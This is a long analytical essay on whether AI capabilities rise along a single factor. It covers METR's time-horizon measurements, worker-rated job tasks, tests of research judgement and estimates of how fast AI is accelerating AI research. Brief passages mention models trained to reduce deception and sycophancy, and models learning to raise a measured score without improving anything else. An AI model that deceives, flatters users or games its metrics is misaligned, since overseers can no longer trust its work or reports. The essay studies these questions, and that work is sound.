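Nguyen and Fithian also estimated ability with a method that relies less on how long tasks take humans. They used an item response model, which gives each AI system one ability and each task one difficulty. The model starts with a difficulty estimate based on task length, then adjusts it according to how the AI systems did on that task and others in its family. After rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons measured in doublings, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match.

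That is not strong evidence for a single factor, because both methods assume one. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't test whether one number per system and one per task are enough. When all systems attempt the same tasks and have the same slope, a system's estimated ability depends almost entirely on how many of its attempts succeed, rather than on which ones. Suppose one system passes every debugging task and fails every machine-learning task, and another does the reverse. If the two groups have the same number of tasks and the tasks are equally long, both systems get the same ability and the same horizon. Any two methods of this kind will therefore rank the systems in nearly the same order, whether or not debugging and machine learning depend on a common ability.

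### Tasks of the same length

METR runs each AI system on the same task several times, and the consistency of the results is a better test of what task length fails to capture. If success depended only on length, a system with a two-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of success on each attempt at a two-hour task. Six attempts would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. But GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of such tasks and failed every attempt at another third.

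The pattern holds across the suite. According to Nguyen and Fithian, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas the simple model predicts about 60%. (The prediction is as high as 60% because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for the system attempting them.)

A rough calculation suggests how much tasks of the same length must differ in difficulty. If their difficulties for GPT-5, in log-odds, follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation must be about 5 to produce the observed split into thirds over six attempts. With an average slope of 0.6, about one in six two-hour tasks would then be at least as hard for GPT-5 as a typical 13-hour task, and about one in six would be no harder than a typical 20-minute task. About 80% of two-hour tasks would be as hard as a typical task whose length is within a factor of 11 of two hours. METR's timing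 errors are closer to a factor of three or four, so they can explain only part of this spread.

The rest could arise in two ways. Some two-hour tasks may be harder than others for every AI system, perhaps because they need a trick that people spot easily. A single-factor account can accommodate this, because it only means that human time is an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Alternatively, each system may have its own strengths, so that GPT-5 always solves some tasks that an equally capable Claude model always fails, and vice versa. In that case, a single ability score for each system would miss these differences.

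Researchers have to compare systems on the same tasks to tell these apart. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they could complete. Some of that must come from length, since every model does better on short tasks. But Kwa and colleagues also report that drawing an easier or harder sample of tasks at a given length moves all the models' horizons in the same direction, so a good part of the difficulty that length doesn't explain is shared across models.

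The rest seems specific to each system. Nguyen and Fithian let every task have its own difficulty but still had to add a term for agreement between attempts by the same system. They explain that ability and difficulty don't fully predict how a system will do on a task.

A model's time horizon can depend heavily on its strength at one kind of task, as Claude Opus 4.6's does. When METR left out the tasks whose details are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the fall came from removing RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour machine-learning problems. On four of these problems, success rates rose from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for Opus 4.5 to 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6.

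Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks. The tasks involve improving a measurable result as far as possible, and Opus 4.6 is generally particularly good at such problems. METR suspects that the episode mainly shows how noisy a horizon becomes when it depends on a few tasks. It is also a reason for caution in forecasting AI research, because about three-quarters of a doubling came from skill at work that is common in AI engineering but is little evidence of how well a model can choose what to study.

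### Messy tasks and whole-work scoring

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. This is the leading objection in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which also argues that people read too much into even the 80% horizons.

To measure how much tidiness matters, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited, the problem is novel or the environment changes during the task. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. In transcripts, models struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to search for information they needed. But success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of these tasks, with no sign that progress on the messier half was levelling off.

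A single-factor account predicts these parallel trends if messiness raises a task's threshold. A separate ability to handle mess could also produce them if it happened to improve at the same pace as other abilities. Either way, the trends count against the idea that AI was advancing only on tidy problems. But they cover a limited range of mess, since even the messiest tasks in the suite have a defined goal and an automatic score.

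Automatic scoring overstates AI performance. METR found in follow-up work that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes one such comparison, in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written SWE-bench bug fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes broke unrelated code or ignored the project's conventions, and others didn't really fix the bug.

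A rejection rate of that size can eliminate a system's 50% horizon rather than just shorten it. If maintainers reject half of the passing work at every task length, a system that passes the tests 90% of the time on even the shortest tasks produces acceptable work only 45% of the time. The rejection rate probably varies with task length, though, and some rejected fixes would need only a small correction. Maintainers also send back plenty of human work, so a fair comparison would hold AI and human work to the same standard.

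Reviewers look for problems that a test writer didn't think to check for. AI research needs similar scrutiny, because an experiment can run without errors and still fail to answer its question. METR's results are good evidence that well-specified technical tasks with automatic scoring share a strong common dimension. They don't show whether the systems that rank highest on that dimension also produce work that an experienced reviewer would accept.

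## Task length and success outside software

Two studies examine whether task length predicts AI success on other kinds of work, as it does on METR's software tasks. One estimates time horizons from existing benchmarks in several fields. In the other, experienced workers judge AI answers to thousands of ordinary job tasks. Their results differ on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

### Nine benchmarks and a self-driving system

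In July 2025 METR estimated horizons from scores that others had published. It chose nine benchmarks for which it could roughly estimate how long the tasks take people, and added data on Tesla's self-driving software.

Where a benchmark had results for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope. Most published scores are a single percentage for the whole benchmark, which isn't enough to estimate both. In those cases METR assumed the average slope from its own software tasks, about 0.6 per doubling of length, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. On multiple-choice tests it also allowed for lucky guesses.

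Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, a score of 50% implies a horizon of one hour, and a score of 90% implies about 19 hours, far longer than any task in the benchmark. If the true slope were 1.2, a score of 90% would imply only about seven hours. The method is therefore most reliable when the horizon falls near the middle of the benchmark's range. When METR tried the method on its own tasks, the estimates were usually within 25% of the original horizons.

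| Kind of task | Best systems' horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Measured separately, from driver interventions | 0.6 doublings a year |

METR's own software horizon, then about 100 minutes, was typical of the first group. Computer use was about two years behind, but that gap appeared to be steady, whereas the gap for self-driving was widening. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these fields.

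Some of METR's inputs are rough. For one programming benchmark, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated the human times from personal experience practising for job interviews. For self-driving, METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task, using figures from a website that collects drivers' reports. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but lacks the data to check, so the slow growth may reflect Tesla's progress more than that of self-driving in general.

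The choice of benchmarks may also make AI look more capable than it is. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and their designers may favor fields where they expect progress soon. METR had hardly any data on skills where AI's time horizon is short, so it couldn't tell whether AI usually catches up on such skills or stagnates. METR says that when and how fast AI research is automated will probably depend on how fast AI improves at the last skills to be automated.

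### Computer use since 2025

The 2025 levels are now out of date. OSWorld, the main computer-use benchmark in METR's comparison, consists of desktop tasks that take people about two minutes each, and people completed 72% of them. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 and the best agent system at 90.2%. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reported that the top models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes.

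Longer computer tasks are still hard for AI agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expenses claim from receipts, bank records and emails, and a new email can change the claim while the agent is working. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the paper's June tests, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. By late November, Steel.dev, which tracks published results, listed 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. The Claude Fable 5.1 score comes from a run by Anthropic that used modified tasks and grading.

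METR's method can roughly convert these scores into time horizons. If every task took 1.6 hours and the slope were 0.6, the last two scores would imply horizons of about 40 and 65 minutes. METR's figures for March 2025 imply about two minutes. The horizon would then have doubled four or five times in roughly a year and a half, close to the pace METR had found. But computer use still lags behind software, where METR's horizon had reached at least 16 hours by May 2026.

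The cause of the lag seems to have changed. In the original OSWorld study, more than 75% of sampled failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. XLANG Lab and collaborators found that agents on the longer tasks click and write code well enough but forget constraints, miss information that arrives partway through and don't check their work. A long research project would expose the same weaknesses.

They also found that the time people take on short tasks was a poor predictor of how hard those tasks were for agents. Of the tasks that people finish in under 30 minutes, 44% were hard for the agents and only 11% were easy. One of the hard tasks involved closing a pop-up that keeps moving. A person can follow the pop-up, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where it was. None of the models they plotted fully completed any task longer than 163 minutes. They conclude that the time-horizon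 trends from software apply only partially to computer use.

### Where length predicts success

METR treats a horizon as meaningful only if the slope is at least 0.25, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by at least 1.28. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models on it fell below that cut-off.

How steeply success fell with task length varied widely across benchmarks. It fell steeply on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. METR suspects that LiveCodeBench's hard problems are harder in ways that have little to do with length. The slope would match the one on METR's own tasks if the hard problems took people 40 times as long as the easy ones, but METR estimated that they take five times as long.

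Length had little effect on success at answering questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a slope of about 0.15. Questions about a longer video don't necessarily take more steps of reasoning, and a person can skip through the video. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the slope weakened as models approached the top score.

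METR suggests that task length may predict difficulty when a longer task has more steps, each of which has to succeed. If so, the slope of success rate against task length depends on how the work is organised as well as on the AI doing it.

### Job tasks rated by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much broader range of work. The title refers to two ways AI might improve.

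In a crashing wave, AI nearly always succeeds at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails at longer ones. As AI improves, that length increases, and tasks just over the old limit quickly go from near-certain failure to near-certain success. In a rising tide, success rates fall much more gradually with task length, and better models raise them by a similar amount on short and long tasks.

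The researchers began with the US Department of Labor's list of 18,786 occupational tasks. They used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for an answer.

The results so far cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. For each example, five of 41 language models each wrote an answer of up to 700 words. A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long the task would take and scored the five answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 meant that it matched an average worker's answer, and 9 meant that it was better than an average worker's. The workers gave 60,845 ratings.

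Answers scored at least 7 in 60% of cases, at least 8 in 49.7%, and 9 in 27%. Success rates were only slightly lower for longer tasks. Each tenfold increase in length reduced the log-odds of a usable answer by 0.27, so the fitted success rate falls from 63% for one-hour tasks to 57% for ten-hour tasks. With METR's slope, where the log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling of length, a system that succeeded at 63% of one-hour tasks would succeed at only 19% of ten-hour tasks.

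Newer models were better at tasks of every length. The curve moved up with almost no change in slope, from 0.27 for the leading models of 2023 and 2024 to 0.28 for those of 2025. A single-factor account predicts this, though parallel investment could also produce it.

Model size had a different effect. Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones by about 0.54 in log-odds on one-minute tasks, but by only half as much on 1,000-minute tasks. If one variable determined success at all lengths, making a model larger and training a newer one should change the curve in the same way. The difference is modest, but it suggests that long tasks need something that improves less with size alone. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need extra training to combine short tasks into long ones.

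### The pace of improvement

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to over 70%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length.

Cutting the failure rate from 30% to 5% takes about 2.6 halvings, or roughly six to seven years at that pace. The log-odds of success give a somewhat shorter estimate of about five years, since they rose by 0.41 a year for the best models and going from 70% success to 95% requires a rise of 2.1. The two estimates differ because a steady rise in log-odds makes failures halve faster once they are rare.

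Progress was slower against a higher standard, with failures to reach the top score of 9 halving only every 3.2 to 4.5 years. That standard may be more relevant for research ideas, because merely acceptable work is often worth little there.

Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound, since growth in computing power may slow. However, the newest model in their study dates from August 2025, before the twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. If progress on job tasks sped up equally, the projected gains would take two and a half years instead of five.

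The same data give a horizon that doubles every 2.7 months, compared with METR's 3.6 months on software. This comparison can mislead because the curve is nearly flat, so raising it slightly moves the point where it crosses 50% to much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. By METR's cut-off of 0.25 per doubling of task length, they shouldn't calculate a horizon at all, because a fall of 0.27 per tenfold increase in length is only about 0.08 per doubling.

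### Why the slopes differ

The gap between 0.08 and 0.6 somewhat overstates the disagreement. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their type of curve to METR's data, the slope was 1.08 per tenfold increase, or about 0.33 per doubling. Fitting one curve to models of very different ability tends to flatten it, which may be why this slope is lower than METR's average. It is still about four times the slope for job tasks.

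Noise in the ratings could explain some of the difference, because random ratings would make the curve look flatter than it is. Nearly every answer had only one rater, so it is unknown how often two workers would have disagreed. But about three-quarters of the ratings would have to be random to flatten a slope of 1.08 to 0.27 around the 50% mark, which is hard to believe of experienced workers who passed attention checks. Random ratings would also make progress over time look slower, so the true failure rate may be falling faster than the study's results indicate.

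Automatic scoring also makes errors. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) rechecked 150 attempts that computer-use benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong.

Errors in task length also flatten a curve, and the workers only estimated their times. Mertens and colleagues simulated such errors and found that the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. METR's slope was still 0.99 per tenfold increase in task length when they excluded its very short tasks.

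Comparing tasks within the same occupation made the slope even flatter, at 0.17, so the data don't show that combining many occupations hides steep curves within each one. Across 22 groups of occupations, the steepest slope was 0.39, for personal care and service, and half of the groups had no statistically significant slope. Computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of 0.29, so METR's focus on software doesn't by itself explain its steeper curve.

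The selection and format of the tasks probably matter more. GPT-4 screened out work that seemed unsuitable for language models, which may have removed many of the long tasks that AI would fail. The remaining tasks had to fit into a short prompt with a short written answer. A job can take a week partly because people have to find information, deal with others and correct mistakes, and the prompt removes much of this work. Someone who reads a 600-word plan may also miss flaws that would appear when a team tried to carry it out, whereas METR's AI systems have to produce something that works.

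The tasks may also differ in kind. In a long program, one wrong step can make everything after it fail, while a long report with one weak paragraph may still be acceptable. Mertens and colleagues show mathematically that the slope can reflect how quickly the number of dependent steps grows with task length. They think this difference may be a more important explanation than errors in the data.

AI research includes both kinds of work. Building and debugging an experiment involves many dependent steps, while a research proposal is text that an expert reads and judges. Life, physical and social science is the occupation group in the study closest to AI research. It had a slope of 0.24 and a success rate of 54.8%, the second lowest of the 22 groups, but the tasks in this group didn't require AI to carry out any research.

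### Common improvement without sudden automation

The table compares the two patterns. It uses the slope for the best models in the study of job tasks (0.31 per tenfold increase) and METR's slope of 0.6 with its recent doubling time. The last two rows assume both trends continue, and month-long tasks are beyond the range either dataset covers well.

| | Job tasks | METR's software tasks |
|---|---|---|
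| Fall in log-odds per doubling of length | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 2.7 months | 3.6 months |
| Rise in log-odds per year | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Time for tasks of one length to go from 10% to 90% success | 10.7 years | 2.2 years |
| Gap between one-hour and month-long tasks reaching the same success rate | 20 months | 27 months |

In both columns, AI reaches any given success rate on long tasks about two years later than on short ones. On job tasks, however, it takes more than a decade to go from usually failing to usually succeeding, so success rates on short and long tasks rise together gradually. The automation window can therefore be narrow even when AI takes many years to become reliable.

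Success rates were also fairly close across occupations, ranging from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation and repair. That gap equals about two years of progress at a rise of 0.41 in log-odds a year. Newer models also improved on older ones by similar amounts in most groups of occupations. This favors a common cause of progress, at least across written tasks that suit language models.

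The average could rise slowly even if success on individual tasks changes abruptly. Each model answered each example only once, so the study can't show whether models always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others, as GPT-5 often did on METR's tasks. If job tasks follow the same pattern, AI may master any one of them quite suddenly, but it will master different tasks in different years, and task length will hardly help predict which come last.

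## AI performance on the different parts of AI research

Neither METR's software tasks nor the written job tasks required an AI system to decide what to study. Newer tests are closer to research, and range from tasks a computer can score in minutes, such as making a program run faster, to choices that may take months to prove right or wrong, such as which project to start. Under a single-factor account, better models should do better across this whole range, although they may still be much worse at one end than the other.

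### Work with a quick, exact score

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked people to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model. Each person had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot with a single task. It compared two AI systems, so it doesn't show how long the work would take without AI.

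MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, involves much more code and no human help. A model works for weeks if necessary to rebuild an existing program from scratch, and some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a best model score of 56% as of early July. The task demands planning and persistence, but the model never has to decide what the program should do, because it is reproducing one that already exists.

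In METR's November 2026 capability update, Kinniment and colleagues model METR's own capability index, the MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the human completion times for the longer tasks behind the update's 3.6-month doubling time are estimates, and METR also added more open-ended tasks.

The doubling time is sensitive to those estimates. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon doubles 3.3 times in a year. If METR's estimates for the new long tasks were double the true times, and its times for the older tasks were right, one of those doublings would be an error and the true doubling time would be about 5.1 months.

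AI agents have also done well at finding new methods when they could measure the results. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had agents work on ten failures of small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* reports that the agents reduced all ten and that their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

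Coming up with a method is closer to research than speeding up a script is. But people had already chosen the failures and worked out how to measure them, and experiments on small models are cheap. Cheap experiments can make up for poor judgement. If each idea independently has a probability p of working, the chance that at least one of n ideas works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A researcher whose ideas work 30% of the time needs nine tries for a 95% chance of at least one success, while an agent whose ideas work 5% of the time needs 59. On a small model, the agent can make all 59 tries. If each try were a three-month training run, it would have to choose ideas that were more likely to work.

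### Work that needs judgement

METR's update also includes tasks that require such choices. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America, which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

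These statements are compatible if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful, in which case even the newest models still design no evaluations that METR would want. They are also compatible if the staff were judging designs by older models, in which case the newest models may already be producing something useful. Either way, models have improved at evaluation design over the past year.

In another of METR's tasks, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No experiment or proof checker can settle how good a philosophical argument is, so the standard has to come from people. A model's low score could therefore be due to either poor judgement or sound but unusual opinions.

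Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement of research ideas more directly in *TASTE*. A model has to choose between two proposals for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels on 60% of the pairs, while the researchers estimate that people would match them on 77%. In November, Wang (2026) reran the test on three newer models and found that two scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*).

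With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The August result is at the edge of that range and was the best of several. If ten models had all guessed, the highest score would typically have been about 58%. The test is therefore weak evidence that any of these models could judge the proposals, and the apparent decline between August and November may be chance.

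The gap between models and people is too large to dismiss as chance. A judge whose true rate of agreement with the experts was 77% would score 60% or less in fewer than one test in a thousand.

Random errors in the labels don't explain the gap either. If experts judge independently and are all equally reliable, each must be right about 87% of the time for two of them to agree 77% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A model that matches their labels on 60% of pairs is then right about 64% of the time, still far below 87%. Mistakes that experts share are a bigger problem. If most experts favor the same fashionable ideas, they will agree with one another even when they are wrong, and the test will mark a model's correct answers as errors in those cases.

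### Why models can prove theorems but not pick proposals

In the same month as the TASTE rerun, AI solved some of the best-known problems in theoretical computer science. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026) describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A day later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, so a panel of experts two years ago might well have given a low score to a proposal to prove that it was higher.

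People had chosen both questions decades earlier, and the proof checker Lean could verify the answers, but the AI systems still had to find the proofs. To find a proof that specialists have missed for decades, a system has to decide which intermediate results to attempt and which approaches to abandon, unless it can try an enormous number of them. So these systems probably have some judgement about research directions, at least in mathematics.

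That makes it unlikely that research judgement is a single separate ability that AI lacks altogether, and the alignment agents' methods are further evidence against this. Judgement about mathematics could still be separate from judgement about AI experiments, just as a good mathematician may be a poor judge of biology projects.

A simpler explanation for the pattern is that some research skills lack a training signal. The models do well on problems where a developer can reward success automatically, but badly at choosing projects and designing evaluations. Training on checkable tasks transfers only partly to other skills, so the gains in mathematics may not carry over to research proposals.

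Some kinds of research judgement may be easier to train than others. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. One is judging whether an improvement on a small model will still appear on a large one, which a developer can check by training the large model. The other is judging whether the quantity being measured reflects what people want, such as a model that is useful in real work. This takes much longer to check, and models can learn to raise the measured number without improving anything else. Designing an evaluation depends mostly on the second kind, because it has to measure the right thing. ronbodkin assumes that AI will improve more slowly at this kind, but has not measured it.

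People often acquire judgement by seeing how their own projects turn out, but AI systems may be poor at learning this way. For its EBR-bench benchmark, Epoch AI had models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and as of July 2026 it had seen little evidence that they learned from experience. A model that can't learn from its past projects has to get its judgement from training, which makes the lack of a training signal more serious.

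These tests don't isolate the effect of feedback, because they also differ in subject. A fairer comparison would have a model rank the alignment agents' methods before anyone had tried them. Researchers could then check the ranking against measured results, without expert labels. If the model ranked the methods badly, it would lack judgement even in a subject where agents had found good methods by experiment.

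### Work inside AI companies

AI companies' own research includes all these kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks that its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, quantifies the difference by predicting METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

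Those ratios amount to five doublings or slightly more, so at 3.6 months per doubling, AI on real company work would be 18 or 19 months behind the benchmark trend. But part of the difference may come from whose time is used to measure task length, since METR's contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same software issues. If OpenAI measures a task by how long its own staff would need, adjusting for this would reduce the factor of 33 to between 1.8 and 6.6, and the lag to between three and ten months.

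METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The public has mostly had to rely on AI companies for this kind of information, as Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

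The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

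The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A single change, such as a larger model, could cause a jump, whereas one would expect faster growth afterwards if AI were helping with research. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a jump without acceleration, but that its unreleased models rule this out.

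METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this highly uncertain. Even if the guess is right, it doesn't show that research tasks are being automated together. AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks, and AI could speed up progress on those by writing code and running experiments while people still chose every research direction.

The public knows least about how much those choices hold progress back, which is the more relevant question. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that it had observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, telling METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,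 so publishing it might not have settled the question.

Anthropic gave different estimates of how much AI had sped up research in the public and private versions of its risk report. In the public version, in August, it said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

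### From code output to research progress

Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, a more dramatic figure than any of those above. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what this implies about researcher uplift, the factor by which a researcher's total useful output rises. The analysis is Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

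Kwa starts from a standard economic formula:

research output = code^α × other work^(1 − α)

Kwa sets α, the share of a researcher's time spent on code before AI, at 0.5 and assumes that AI helps only with code. Producing eight times as much code then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1 between code and other work. For other values, let s be the factor by which AI speeds up each hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in the best way,

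uplift = (α × s^(σ − 1) + 1 − α)^(1/(σ − 1))

increase in code = s^σ × uplift^(1 − σ)

The table shows the combinations that would produce an eightfold increase in code.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly depends on whether code and other work are good or poor substitutes. If they are poor substitutes, extra code is worth little, but researchers would have produced eight times as much of it only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which frees most of their time for other work. If they are good substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so AI can speed up coding by less and still produce the eightfold increase.

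The same reasoning gives a rough idea of σ, on which there has been almost no evidence. At σ = 0, as in Amdahl's law, code output could at most double, because doubling it would require twice as much of everything else. Kwa thinks it reasonable to assume that AI speeds up coding by less than 23 times and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it. If so, σ is above 0.5, and work that AI can't do slows research down less than Amdahl's law implies. At σ = 0.5, unlimited code that took no time to write would raise a researcher's output fourfold instead of twofold.

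All of this assumes that new lines of code are as useful as old ones. In an earlier METR experiment, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the real increase is 4.4 times and the uplift is about 2.1. Nate Rush, a critic of the analysis, suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6 by Kwa's formula.

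Kwa replies that padding can't explain most of the recent growth. Output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier. But researchers may also spend too much time on code because it has become more enjoyable to write. In the earlier METR experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. After allowing for such problems, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 for the uplift.

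Research also needs computing power for experiments, so its overall pace rises by less than researchers' output. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research rises with researcher uplift to the power 0.55. By this rule, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. The amount of code produced could therefore increase eightfold while the pace of research slightly less than doubles.

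Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's doubled rate of progress to the uplift needed to produce it. Part of progress comes from extra computing power for training, so to double the total, researchers must find better algorithms two to three times as fast. They also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as labor, their uplift must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

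The difference between a 2.5-fold and a tenfold uplift matters for whether research tasks are being automated together. If coding took half of researchers' time and AI helped with nothing else, AI would have to speed up coding 100 times to produce a tenfold uplift at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, no speed-up would be enough, because the uplift could not exceed fourfold. So if Cotra is right, AI is probably speeding up much of the other work too, such as planning experiments and interpreting results.

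However, Cotra's estimate depends heavily on its starting figure. If the true acceleration is 1.4, METR's result with all developers' models included, the first steps of the same calculation give an uplift of about three, close to Kwa's. Staff reports don't settle the question. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR judged that a staff survey on what the model could do was little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

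Kwa's figures also describe an earlier period, and AI may now help with more kinds of work. Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview described the speed-up as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment."

### If judgement were a year behind

Suppose that AI's research judgement is improving as fast as its other skills but is a year behind them. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, AI's horizon on judgement tasks would be about a tenth of its horizon on other work. If the last month-long tasks to be automated needed judgement, the automation window for tasks from one hour to one month would be 39 months instead of 27.

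Most of the results so far would look the same whether models' judgement were a year behind or not improving at all. In both cases, today's models would do worse than people at scoring arguments and choosing proposals, and Anthropic's code output would grow much faster than its research. AECI wouldn't show the difference either, because it covers well-specified tasks.

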